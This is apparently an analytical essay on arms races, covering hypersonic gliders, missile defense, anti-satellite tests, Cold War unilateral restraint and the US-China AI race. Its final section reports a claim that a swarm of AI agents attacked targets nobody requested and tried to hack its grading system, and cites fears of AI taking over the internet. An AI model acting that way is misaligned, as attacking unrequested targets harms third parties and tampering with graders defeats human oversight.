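American gliders do not protect against Russia's Avangard, which threatens American cities that Russian ballistic missiles could already destroy. The United States relies on its own nuclear missiles to deter both. China's DF-17 is a more serious problem because it makes American bases harder to defend. The American Dark Eagle could help by destroying Chinese launchers before they fired, but the United States would want to do that even if every Chinese missile were ballistic.

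The weapons look alike but serve different purposes. Russia and China want gliders that can get through missile defenses, and Avangard carries a nuclear warhead. The United States is not known to be developing nuclear gliders. It wants conventional ones to get past air defenses that would shoot down its aircraft and cruise missiles, and it already wanted something similar in 2003. The Russian and Chinese programs better explain why the United States began funding gliders on a large scale than how it plans to use them, and in that sense its response is mostly an effort to match a rival's weapon.

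Analysts disagree about whether to call this an arms race. Fulco, in *US-China-Russia Hypersonic Weapons Race Accelerates*, treats the ARRW contract as the latest sign of one. In February 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, would only call it a competition. Others argue that each country builds gliders for its own needs, and that Russia and China are responding to American missile defenses more than to American gliders. They are probably right about how the Russian and Chinese programs began, but a program built in response to missile defenses is still a reaction to an American weapon.

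The new American missiles may also add to China's original fear of a first strike followed by missile defense. Lozano has said that Dark Eagle has a range of 3,500 kilometers and can hit "mainland China from Guam" (TWZ's *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge*), so Chinese planners now have to consider that the first strike could come from a fast weapon. If both sides think they could lose their missiles within minutes, each has more reason to fire first in a crisis.

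A direct answer to gliders would be an interceptor that can shoot them down. In 2024 the United States and Japan agreed to develop one for the gliding part of the flight, and the United States has since announced a much larger missile defense plan.

### Golden Dome and the end of New START

In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile defense for the whole United States, now called Golden Dome, with some of its interceptors in space. It is meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles, including hypersonic ones, whereas in 2022 the Pentagon's policy was still to rely on nuclear deterrence against Russia's long-range missiles. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion. Experts disagree about the cost and about whether the system can work.

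Russia kept its Avangard glider program going in case the United States built a nationwide missile defense, which it did not yet have. The United States is now planning such a defense, partly because of gliders. If this continues, it will be a clearer action-reaction spiral than anything earlier in Avangard's history.

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the Golden Dome plan deeply destabilizing and criticized its weapons in space. Later that month, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon it. Both countries already had weapons for getting past a missile defense, and objecting doesn't commit them to building more, so these statements are not evidence that Golden Dome has caused a new one.

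New START had limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. It covered Avangard because it covered the SS-19, and Russia showed the system to American inspectors in November 2019. The treaty might not have covered other gliders. According to Heller, both governments held that a glide vehicle did not meet the treaty's definitions because it does not follow a ballistic path for most of its flight. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it ended if the United States did the same, and warned that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement.

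Now that New START has ended, Russia can respond to a missile defense by putting more warheads on its existing missiles. This takes no new technology, so the treaty's end may make Avangard less important to Russia and Golden Dome harder to build. China was never bound by the treaty and could always add warheads.

No country has stopped work on gliders to see whether the others would follow. In 2016 Dvorkin proposed three-way talks on how many of these weapons each side needed, which he hoped might lead to limits. The Congressional Research Service doubts that countries would accept limits on gliders without limits on missile defenses. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a bargain in 1972. To make another, the United States would have to give up at least part of Golden Dome.

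## Anti-satellite weapon tests, 2007 to 2021

An interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can usually hit a satellite too, and a satellite is the easier target because it follows a predictable orbit. Between 2007 and 2021, China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile launched from land or sea. These missiles were direct-ascent anti-satellite weapons (ASATs), which climb straight to their targets without going into orbit. The superpowers had tested ASATs during the Cold War, but nobody had destroyed a satellite for about twenty years before China's test in 2007.

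### The four tests

| Date | Country | Target | Altitude | Tracked pieces | How long they stayed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | About 860 km | About 3,500 | Most are still in orbit |
| February 20, 2008 | United States | USA-193, a failed spy satellite | About 250 km | About 175 | The last fell in October 2009 |
| March 27, 2019 | India | Microsat-R, launched two months earlier | About 280 km | About 130 | The last fell in 2022 |
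| November 15, 2021 | Russia | Kosmos-1408, a dead Soviet spy satellite | About 480 km | About 1,800 | Most fell within two years |

China gave no warning of the test and said nothing about it for twelve days. A foreign ministry spokesman then confirmed it and said it was not aimed at any country. Analysts have disagreed about the motive ever since. Ashley Tellis, an American strategist, argued in 2007 that China wanted to be able to disable the satellites that American forces would depend on to communicate, navigate and find targets in a war over Taiwan. Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis, who had talked to Chinese specialists, thought the test was mainly the result of a technology program that had started in the 1980s and now had a weapon ready to test. Both explanations could be right, because Tellis was explaining why China would want an anti-satellite weapon, and Kulacki and Lewis were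 explaining why it tested one in 2007.

The United States announced its plan to shoot down the satellite USA-193 a week in advance. The satellite had failed soon after its launch in December 2006 and was about to fall out of orbit with roughly 450 kilograms of toxic hydrazine fuel in its tank. Officials said the tank might survive reentry and hurt someone. A Navy cruiser near Hawaii hit the satellite with an SM-3 missile-defense interceptor running modified software. Many outside analysts doubted the official reason because the chance that the tank would land intact near people was very small. They suspected that the Pentagon wanted to answer China, test the interceptor against a satellite, or prevent secret equipment from landing in an unfriendly country.

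Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the Indian test on television and said it was not directed against anyone. His foreign ministry said India had needed to verify that it could protect its own satellites. The test came two weeks before a national election, so Modi also had a domestic reason to publicize it. Many analysts think India also feared that a future ban on ASAT tests might favor countries that had already tested, as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had done by recognizing as nuclear powers only those that had tested a bomb before 1967. India first tested one in 1974 and remains outside the treaty. The foreign ministry hinted at this concern in 2019, when it said that India expected to help draft future law on weapons in space as a country with proven technology.

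Russia used a missile called Nudol, which it had launched about ten times since 2014 without hitting anything. *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) recounts that debris from the test endangered the Russian, American and European astronauts on the International Space Station. The crew sheltered in their capsules. Russia's defense ministry said the fragments were harmless and that it was responding to American military activity in space. Some analysts saw the test as a warning to the West, since Russian troops were then gathering near Ukraine. A simpler explanation is that after about ten test flights, the missile was due for a test against a real target.

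### Why altitude matters

Even a few hundred kilometers up, thin air slows orbiting objects, so they sink into denser air, slow faster and eventually burn up. The air at 860 kilometers is thousands of times thinner than at 250, so a fragment can stay up for decades or longer at the higher altitude but would fall within weeks or months from the lower one. The US Defense Intelligence Agency expects debris from anti-satellite tests in low orbit to last decades to centuries, according to Karabashian (2026), in *DIA’s Challenges to Security in Space 2026*.

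A low test still throws some fragments upward. NASA said that some of the Indian debris was reaching altitudes above the space station, which orbits at about 400 kilometers. But each fragment's new orbit passes through the point where the satellite broke up, so a fragment that climbed to 1,000 kilometers still dipped to 280 or lower about every hour and a half, and drag from the denser air there shrank its orbit. The Indian debris therefore came down, though some of it took about three years rather than the few weeks that Indian officials had predicted. The Chinese debris does not have to pass through air that dense until its orbit has decayed.

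Small fragments are dangerous because of their speed. Two objects in low orbit can collide at 10 kilometers a second, and at that speed a one-kilogram piece carries as much energy as about 12 kilograms of TNT.

The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) lists 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 were still in orbit. The four tests since 2007 account for about 5,600 of the total, and the Cold War tests for most of the rest. The foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) listed 6,851 pieces, with 2,920 in orbit, so about 200 came down between the two counts while trackers added 53 to the catalog. Most of the debris still in orbit is from China's 2007 test.

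### Was it tit for tat?

Each country's anti-satellite program has a longer history than the order of the tests suggests, although each country seemed to be responding to the one before.

Before the 2007 test, China had launched the same missile in 2005 and 2006 without destroying anything. The program therefore predates President George W. Bush's 2006 space policy, which said the United States would deny enemies the use of space if necessary, and cannot have been a response to it. It could have been a response to earlier American decisions. In January 2001 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, soon to be defense secretary, had warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor" and urged the country to prepare to fight in space, and the ABM Treaty ended the next year. Chinese military writers cited American missile defense and space doctrine as reasons for China to have a space deterrent. But they were writing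 for publication, and no minutes of the leadership's discussions are available to show whether the leaders agreed.

China's 2007 test followed two decades in which the United States destroyed no satellites. Believers in the deterrence model can cite this as evidence that restraint does not work, but Chinese planners had little reason to treat the lack of American tests as a promise. The United States was refusing to negotiate a treaty on space weapons and was building missile defenses whose interceptors could reach satellites in low orbit.

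In 2008 the United States shot down a failed satellite with an SM-3, an interceptor it had already built to stop missiles and needed only weeks to adapt. The shot looks like a reply to the Chinese test because it came thirteen months later, and that test may well have made American officials readier to take it.

India reacted to China more clearly, though slowly. Within a few years of the Chinese test, Indian defense scientists were speaking publicly about an anti-satellite weapon, and by 2012 the head of the defense research agency said that India had all the necessary parts. He later said the government of the time had not let the agency test one. The parts came from an existing missile-defense program, which India had started mainly because of Pakistan. The Chinese test gave Indian scientists a reason to adapt that technology. A change of government and the fear of a treaty restricting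 such tests help explain why India tested its weapon in 2019.

In 2009 Vladimir Popovkin, a Russian deputy defense minister, said that Russia could not sit and watch while other countries developed anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons, and that it was working on its own. But Russia had inherited decades of Soviet ASAT work, and its Nudol missile appears to be related to the missile defense of Moscow. India's 2019 test cannot have prompted Nudol, which Russia had already been launching for five years.

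The strongest link is therefore between China's test and India's. None of the four tests was as quick a reaction as the Soviet approval of the Kontakt anti-satellite weapon in 1984. Missile defense connects the four programs better than the satellite tests do, because it supplied most of the technology for at least three of them and gave China and Russia a grievance to cite. After 2007 China described several launches of the same type of interceptor as missile-defense tests, and other governments could not easily distinguish these from anti-satellite tests.

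### The pledge of April 2022

Anti-satellite tests differ from most weapons tests because their debris also endangers the tester's own spacecraft. Russia's destruction of Kosmos-1408 endangered its own cosmonauts, and in January 2022 the Chinese space agency reported that a fragment of the satellite had passed within 14.5 meters of a Chinese research satellite. Countries with more satellites have more to lose from debris, so the incentive to stop testing grows with a country's space program.

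On April 18, 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent ASAT missiles, whether or not other countries did the same. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France made the same commitment that year, and by the end of 2023, 37 states had made it, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all countries not to conduct such tests. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) notes that China and Russia voted against the resolution; India abstained. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites since 2007, only the United States has committed to ending such tests.

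Each side wanted to ban what worried it most about the other. Russia and China objected that the resolution left countries free to build and deploy space weapons. They preferred a treaty they had proposed in February 2008, which would have banned placing weapons in orbit. That treaty would not have covered ground-launched missiles, including the one China had tested in 2007.

The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had already shown twice that it could hit a satellite and has more satellites to lose than any other country. The pledge is also narrow. The United States can still build and deploy direct-ascent missiles, fire them past a satellite or at an empty point in space, and test interceptors against missiles. The pledge covers tests but not use in war, and it does not apply to jammers, lasers, cyberattacks or weapons launched from other satellites. Apart from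 the pledge, Smith writes, the only restrictions on American space weapons come from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, chiefly its ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021. Five years is too short a gap to show that the American pledge stopped the tests, since the gap between the American and Indian tests was more than twice as long. If tests came at random at the 2007 to 2021 rate of about one every four years, a gap this long would occur roughly a quarter of the time. China had also gone fifteen years without destroying another satellite before the United States made the pledge. The outcry over debris in 2007 and the ability to keep testing its missiles without hitting satellites probably influenced China more than the pledge did.

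### Weapons that leave less debris, and one that could leave more

The Secure World Foundation finds that countries in active wars are using only nondestructive weapons against satellites and their signals. The competition has also moved into orbit. In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force said Chinese satellites were "practicing dogfighting," meaning they were maneuvering close to one another.

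On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons." It was the first time an American official had acknowledged this, and Meink would not say what the weapons were. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said they might be jammers, which leave no debris. She worried that China and Russia would cite the statement to justify their own offensive programs.

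China went further in late October, according to AsiaOne's *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), when a satellite named Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from the earth. It is unclear whether the projectile hit. American officials see the weapon as a threat to satellites as well as missiles. The Pentagon confirmed that China had tested a space weapon but gave no details. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* that, according to two people familiar with the test, it left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. The test would not have broken the American pledge even if China had joined it, because the weapon was fired from orbit and the target was a missile.

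The Chinese test came about six weeks after Meink's announcement, but the announcement did not cause the program. China had put Shiyan-33 into orbit on March 27, almost six months before Meink spoke, according to Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*. Golden Dome is a more plausible cause, since it includes interceptors in space and Trump ordered it fourteen months before the launch. Fourteen months would have been quick but possible, because Meink said American contractors had gone from a first contract to flight-ready interceptors in under a year. China might equally have been working on the idea for much longer. Trevithick and Altman also raise the possibility that knowledge of the Chinese satellite influenced the American announcement, and say that nobody outside the two governments knows.

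Each government describes its own weapons as a response to the other side's. Senior American officials say Chinese and Russian threats created the demand for weapons in orbit. Deng (2026), in *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*, quotes the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping comparing this claim to a thief crying "stop thief." The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, four days after China's foreign ministry issued a paper urging countries to oppose "offensive military policies in outer space." China tested its own weapon shortly before or after the article appeared.

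Russia may be preparing a much more destructive weapon. In early 2024 American officials said it was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. That April Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the Outer Space Treaty. China abstained. In November 2026 German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S within weeks. The satellite had been ready near Moscow for several years, according to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026). The Russian embassy in Berlin called the accusations unfounded and part of a propaganda campaign, and the German government would not confirm them.

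A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable an estimated third of the satellites in low orbit within hours or days, and debris could damage others later. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, told Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, that it would probably also destroy Russia's own satellites and those of its partners, including China. Russia could still lose less than the West, because Western forces rely on satellites more than Russian forces do. Missiles are also poorly suited to attacking commercial networks of thousands of small satellites, such as the one Ukraine uses, because each missile destroys only one satellite, while a nuclear explosion could disable many.

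The American pledge probably did not cause this program. In February 2022, two months before Harris announced the pledge, Russia launched Kosmos-2553, a satellite that American officials believe is connected to the program. Russian officials say it tests equipment under radiation. If the American account is right, Russia was already exploring weapons that could affect more than one satellite when the United States gave up destructive tests of single-satellite weapons, and the pledge did not persuade Russia to stop.

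## When one side stopped first: biological weapons in 1969 and tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

The American pledge of 2022 covered only one kind of test, but the United States had twice before given up whole classes of weapons before the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and within about two years Soviet leaders secretly approved a huge expansion of theirs. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later.

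### Nixon's renunciation

Soon after taking office, Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons policy, the first in more than 15 years, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). The Pentagon insisted that it needed such weapons to match the Soviet Union's, but Nixon rejected that argument, as Time's *Defense* reported. On November 25 he renounced biological warfare, even in retaliation. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years while American and foreign reporters watched.

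Nixon's order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, still allowed research for defense, including any study of "offensive aspects" that defense required. That exception was reasonable, but defensive and offensive research look much the same from outside a laboratory. Soviet officials could therefore suspect cheating even if every American scientist obeyed the order.

Britain, which had also given up biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such weapons. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

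### Why Moscow expanded

The Soviet program dated from 1928, so the American one did not cause it. By the late 1960s the Soviet program was doing badly, so this was when Moscow was most likely to match American restraint. Soviet biology had not recovered from Stalin's and Khrushchev's suppression of genetics, and many officers thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the later program, recalled that the military command had considered shutting the work down. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks Nixon's decision may have strengthened the doubters.

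Zilinskas credits two men with reviving the program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who became a scientific adviser to the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West and knew that the military had money. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, he said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate. His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the program since 1954 and had to defend it against skeptics in his own ministry.

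Leitenberg dates the approval of the expansion to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet government signed the treaty. A secret edict that year ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organization that looked civilian but answered to the Defense Ministry. Biopreparat and three government ministries eventually had 40 to 50 facilities between them.

It is still unclear what Soviet leaders wanted the weapons for. Many of the scientists interviewed thought the target was China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969, but none of them had a high enough clearance to have seen the war plans. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff might also have wanted to use the weapons against Americans who survived a nuclear war. But Leitenberg found no Soviet system that could have delivered biological weapons to the continental United States, which suggests that the planners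 mainly had Europe and China in mind.

Brezhnev may also have had a political motive. He was improving relations with Washington, and in 1971 he reportedly assured the Politburo that the country would "continue massive military programs" and be ready to take a more aggressive line by the mid-1980s. If the report is accurate, it is good evidence for the deterrence model, since a leader who says this is unlikely to reciprocate restraint.

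### What Soviet officials said about American cheating

The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do so too. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. According to the official account, the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Touring an empty laboratory could not disprove this claim. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons buildings in August 1972 and complained of the visit's "superficiality."

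Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American program was over. But they did not necessarily tell their subordinates, and military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals get money. Some officers may have sincerely believed that the program was continuing. In 1970, a year after Nixon's announcement, an American army journal published an article speculating about future biological weapons. A Soviet military journal would rarely have printed such an article without official approval, so Soviet readers could have taken the American one for policy.

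The briefings show how the program's managers justified it to their staff, which is weaker evidence of what the leaders believed. They do suggest that Nixon's decision had some effect, because Smirnov's side could no longer point to an open American program and had to claim there was a hidden one.

### The American deception

American intelligence may have helped Smirnov's case. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, according to Leitenberg, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, about a year and a half after the announcement.

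Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, made the story public and asked in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether the Americans had been a little too clever. He also found an index entry for a Soviet decree of August 1967 that reviewed the evidence of an extensive American program and called for matching preparations, though he could not obtain the decree. The United States did have such a program in 1967, so the decree was at least partly a response to a real one. According to Domaradskij, the Soviet program was still struggling afterward, so the decree cannot have accomplished much.

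Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They suggested that it might have led the Soviets to make much more of one particular weapon, as Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both claims can be true, because false reports could have enlarged one part of a program that was going ahead anyway.

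Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, which never mention the American messages. The documents are weak evidence about a decision made 15 years before the earliest of them. The interviews are stronger evidence, though very few people knew about the program in 1971. Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American program, yet the Soviet program continued for two decades, which is the best reason to doubt that the deception was decisive. The messages probably gave supporters of the Soviet program a useful argument, but Ovchinnikov and Smirnov already had their own reasons to support it.

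### How the program came out

Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal to renounce the hydrogen bomb relied on a test being hard to hide. Biological weapons give no such signal. American officials became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

The West learned the scale of the program from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet weapons institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The United States and Britain protested privately in March 1990. Over the next 14 months or so, Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the program. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, but Politburo documents show that he knew about it. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons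 system, 1990* (2010) describes Soviet leaders debating how to keep it hidden.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological laboratories to visitors, but talks on how to arrange the visits collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders, and under Putin the government again denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program. Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence when the work stopped or whether all of it did.

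### The exchange of September and October 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, have a short range and are meant for use on or near a battlefield. On September 27, 1991, a month after hard-liners in Moscow had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all of its ground-launched tactical weapons, which the Pentagon put at about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. The United States would also take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines and cut its stock of nuclear bombs for aircraft by about two-thirds. On October 5 Gorbachev promised largely the same for Soviet forces, and a few months later Yeltsin repeated the promise with somewhat deeper cuts in air-launched weapons. The three statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

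Bush chose this method partly because a treaty would have taken years, and he worried that Moscow might lose control of its warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. Soviet officials had the same worry, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. An armed opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize nuclear weapons, and the Soviet army had begun moving tactical warheads out of most of the outlying republics before Bush spoke. Gorbachev also wanted to save money and improve his standing with Bush.

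The Soviet withdrawal was therefore already partly under way, but moving warheads out of Azerbaijan did not require Gorbachev to destroy artillery shells in Russia. Bush's announcement gave him a reason to go much further. It also made the cuts easier to defend at home, because the Americans had gone first.

### What each side carried out

The United States finished its cuts in 2003, five years later than planned. Russia probably finished in 2006 or 2007. Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries together removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons from their arsenals and dismantled most of them, a deeper cut than any treaty had achieved.

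Nobody verified the reductions. The presidents had promised to cut fractions of their arsenals without giving the totals, and they provided for neither inspections nor an exchange of data. Gorbachev had also proposed negotiating a verifiable treaty, but the Americans were not ready to, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. From 1997 the two sides shared figures as percentages through a NATO-Russia council, but this stopped in 1999 because of the war in Kosovo.

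In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent. General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, who was in charge of Russia's warheads, said in 2007 that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised only 64 percent. By one unofficial estimate, the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 tactical weapons in 1991. If that is right, a 75 percent cut left Russia with more than 5,000, and a 64 percent cut would have left it with nearly 8,000.

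The governments also disagreed about where the remaining weapons could be kept. Both had promised to put some naval warheads in "central storage." The Americans took this to mean places far from the ships that could carry the warheads, while the Russians took it to mean any depot run by the department responsible for warheads, even one at a naval base. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia could put the weapons back on its ships "if necessary."

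Russia declared in late 2004 that the initiatives did not bind it, but it kept making the cuts. In 2018 its foreign ministry called them "fully relevant." But in 2023 Putin said Russia had sent tactical warheads to Belarus, where there had been none since the early 1990s. The initiatives also have American critics. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) discussed them under the heading "The Pernicious Effects of Arms Control on Extended Deterrence." Extended deterrence is the American promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons. Russia has many more tactical weapons than the United States, though it also started with more.

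### Why the results differed

| | Biological weapons | Tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Moscow hid the whole program, partly behind a civilian organization | Both sides admitted having the weapons but not how many |
| Verification | A treaty without inspections | Matching promises without inspections |
| Soviet leaders' aims | Military advantage, new technology and perhaps a weapon against China | Control of the warheads, savings and American goodwill |
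| Was the weapon still wanted? | The military was divided until the supporters won | Not in such numbers, or in the outlying republics |

Verification cannot explain the different results, because neither case had any. Inspections might have exposed Biopreparat sooner and would have settled the argument over Russia's percentages. But Russia destroyed thousands of tactical weapons that it could probably have kept without being caught.

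The change of Soviet leaders only partly explains the difference between the two cases. Gorbachev was far more willing to disarm than Brezhnev had been, yet he was still denying the biological program in July 1991, less than three months before he matched Bush's cuts. He could cut nuclear artillery shells openly and take credit for it, but to close the biological program openly he would have had to admit that his country had been breaking a treaty since 1975 and confront the officers who ran the program and regularly lied to him. Leitenberg adds that Gorbachev's hold on power was then at its weakest.

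In 1971 the Soviet program's supporters had reasons for wanting the weapon that did not depend on what the Americans did, which Richardson's equations represent with the term h. American restraint could not remove those reasons, and it may even have made the weapons more attractive, since Soviet planners could hope to surprise an enemy that had stopped preparing for them. But a real American program would hardly have discouraged Smirnov, who had to make one up to win his argument. The Soviet program's expansion shows that American restraint failed to stop it, but gives little reason to think that restraint caused the expansion.

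The 1991 exchange supports the spiral model less than it first appears to, because the Cold War was ending and both governments had lost much of their own motive for keeping these weapons. Some cuts would have followed whichever side announced them first. The exchange does show that a unilateral announcement can bring cuts faster than a treaty when the rival also wants to be rid of the weapon. Harold Brown's complaint that the Soviets built when the Americans cut describes what happened in 1971 but not in 1991.

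Two later presidents tried the same approach with long-range weapons. In November 2001 George W. Bush told Putin that he would cut the American arsenal by two-thirds and suggested doing it without a formal agreement. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and they signed a very short one the following May. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed that each side cut to about 1,000 warheads, a third below the New START limit, through a joint declaration. By then Russia was more concerned about American missile defenses and long-range conventional weapons, and it refused to discuss lower numbers unless the United States also discussed them.

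## American and Chinese AI: how each side uses the other as a reason

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and people in each country cite the other as a reason to move faster. Much of the American argument is about AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Its supporters think that the first country to build such a system could dominate the rest, and that the United States must therefore build one before China does. Critics answer that the Chinese government has mostly pursued other goals, and that American talk of a race could start one.

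| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | | National plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| November 2024 | A commission proposes a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AGI | |
| January 2025 | | DeepSeek releases a model close to the best American ones |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race* | Action plan on global AI governance |
| August 2025 | | Plan to spread AI through the economy |
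| September 12 to 14, 2026 | The head of Anthropic proposes slowing down | The commerce ministry condemns the proposal |
| September 23 to 25, 2026 | Trump hosts Xi in Washington | |
| November 19, 2026 | | Xi hosts Trump in Shenzhen |

### The American case for racing

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 annual report for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The comparison is awkward because the leaders of the original Manhattan Project overestimated the German effort they spent much of the war racing.

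The Trump administration wants "global AI dominance," and in September 2026 Trump summed up his view as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In its Action Plan of July 2025, the administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and sought to approve data centers faster and sell more American AI to allies. It did not propose a government project to build AGI, and private companies still build the leading American systems.

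Company leaders make similar arguments, and many of them would gain from light regulation or from limits on Chinese competitors. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in favor of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in a paper on two possible futures for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and that America's main task was to avoid helping China's Communist Party catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that China was the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism" terrified him, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

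### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei (2026) combined this fear of China with a call for restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

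His plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

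*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world." He argues that Chinese projects would take safety risks that American companies were avoiding and, if those risks did not end in disaster, could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore thinks the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China.

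Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months and Chinese companies in 33. By Amodei's rule, the Americans could spend up to nine extra months on safety. But nobody knows the lead exactly. If it could be anything from 3 to 15 months, a planner who assumes the worst will allow only three. A longer lead would leave more time for safety, and in the same essay Amodei asks the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them.

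The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agreed that a commercial race to the bottom was dangerous and noted that Anthropic was winning it, but did not want the industry to police itself. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay with principles for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that essay.

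### Chinese plans and the reaction to DeepSeek

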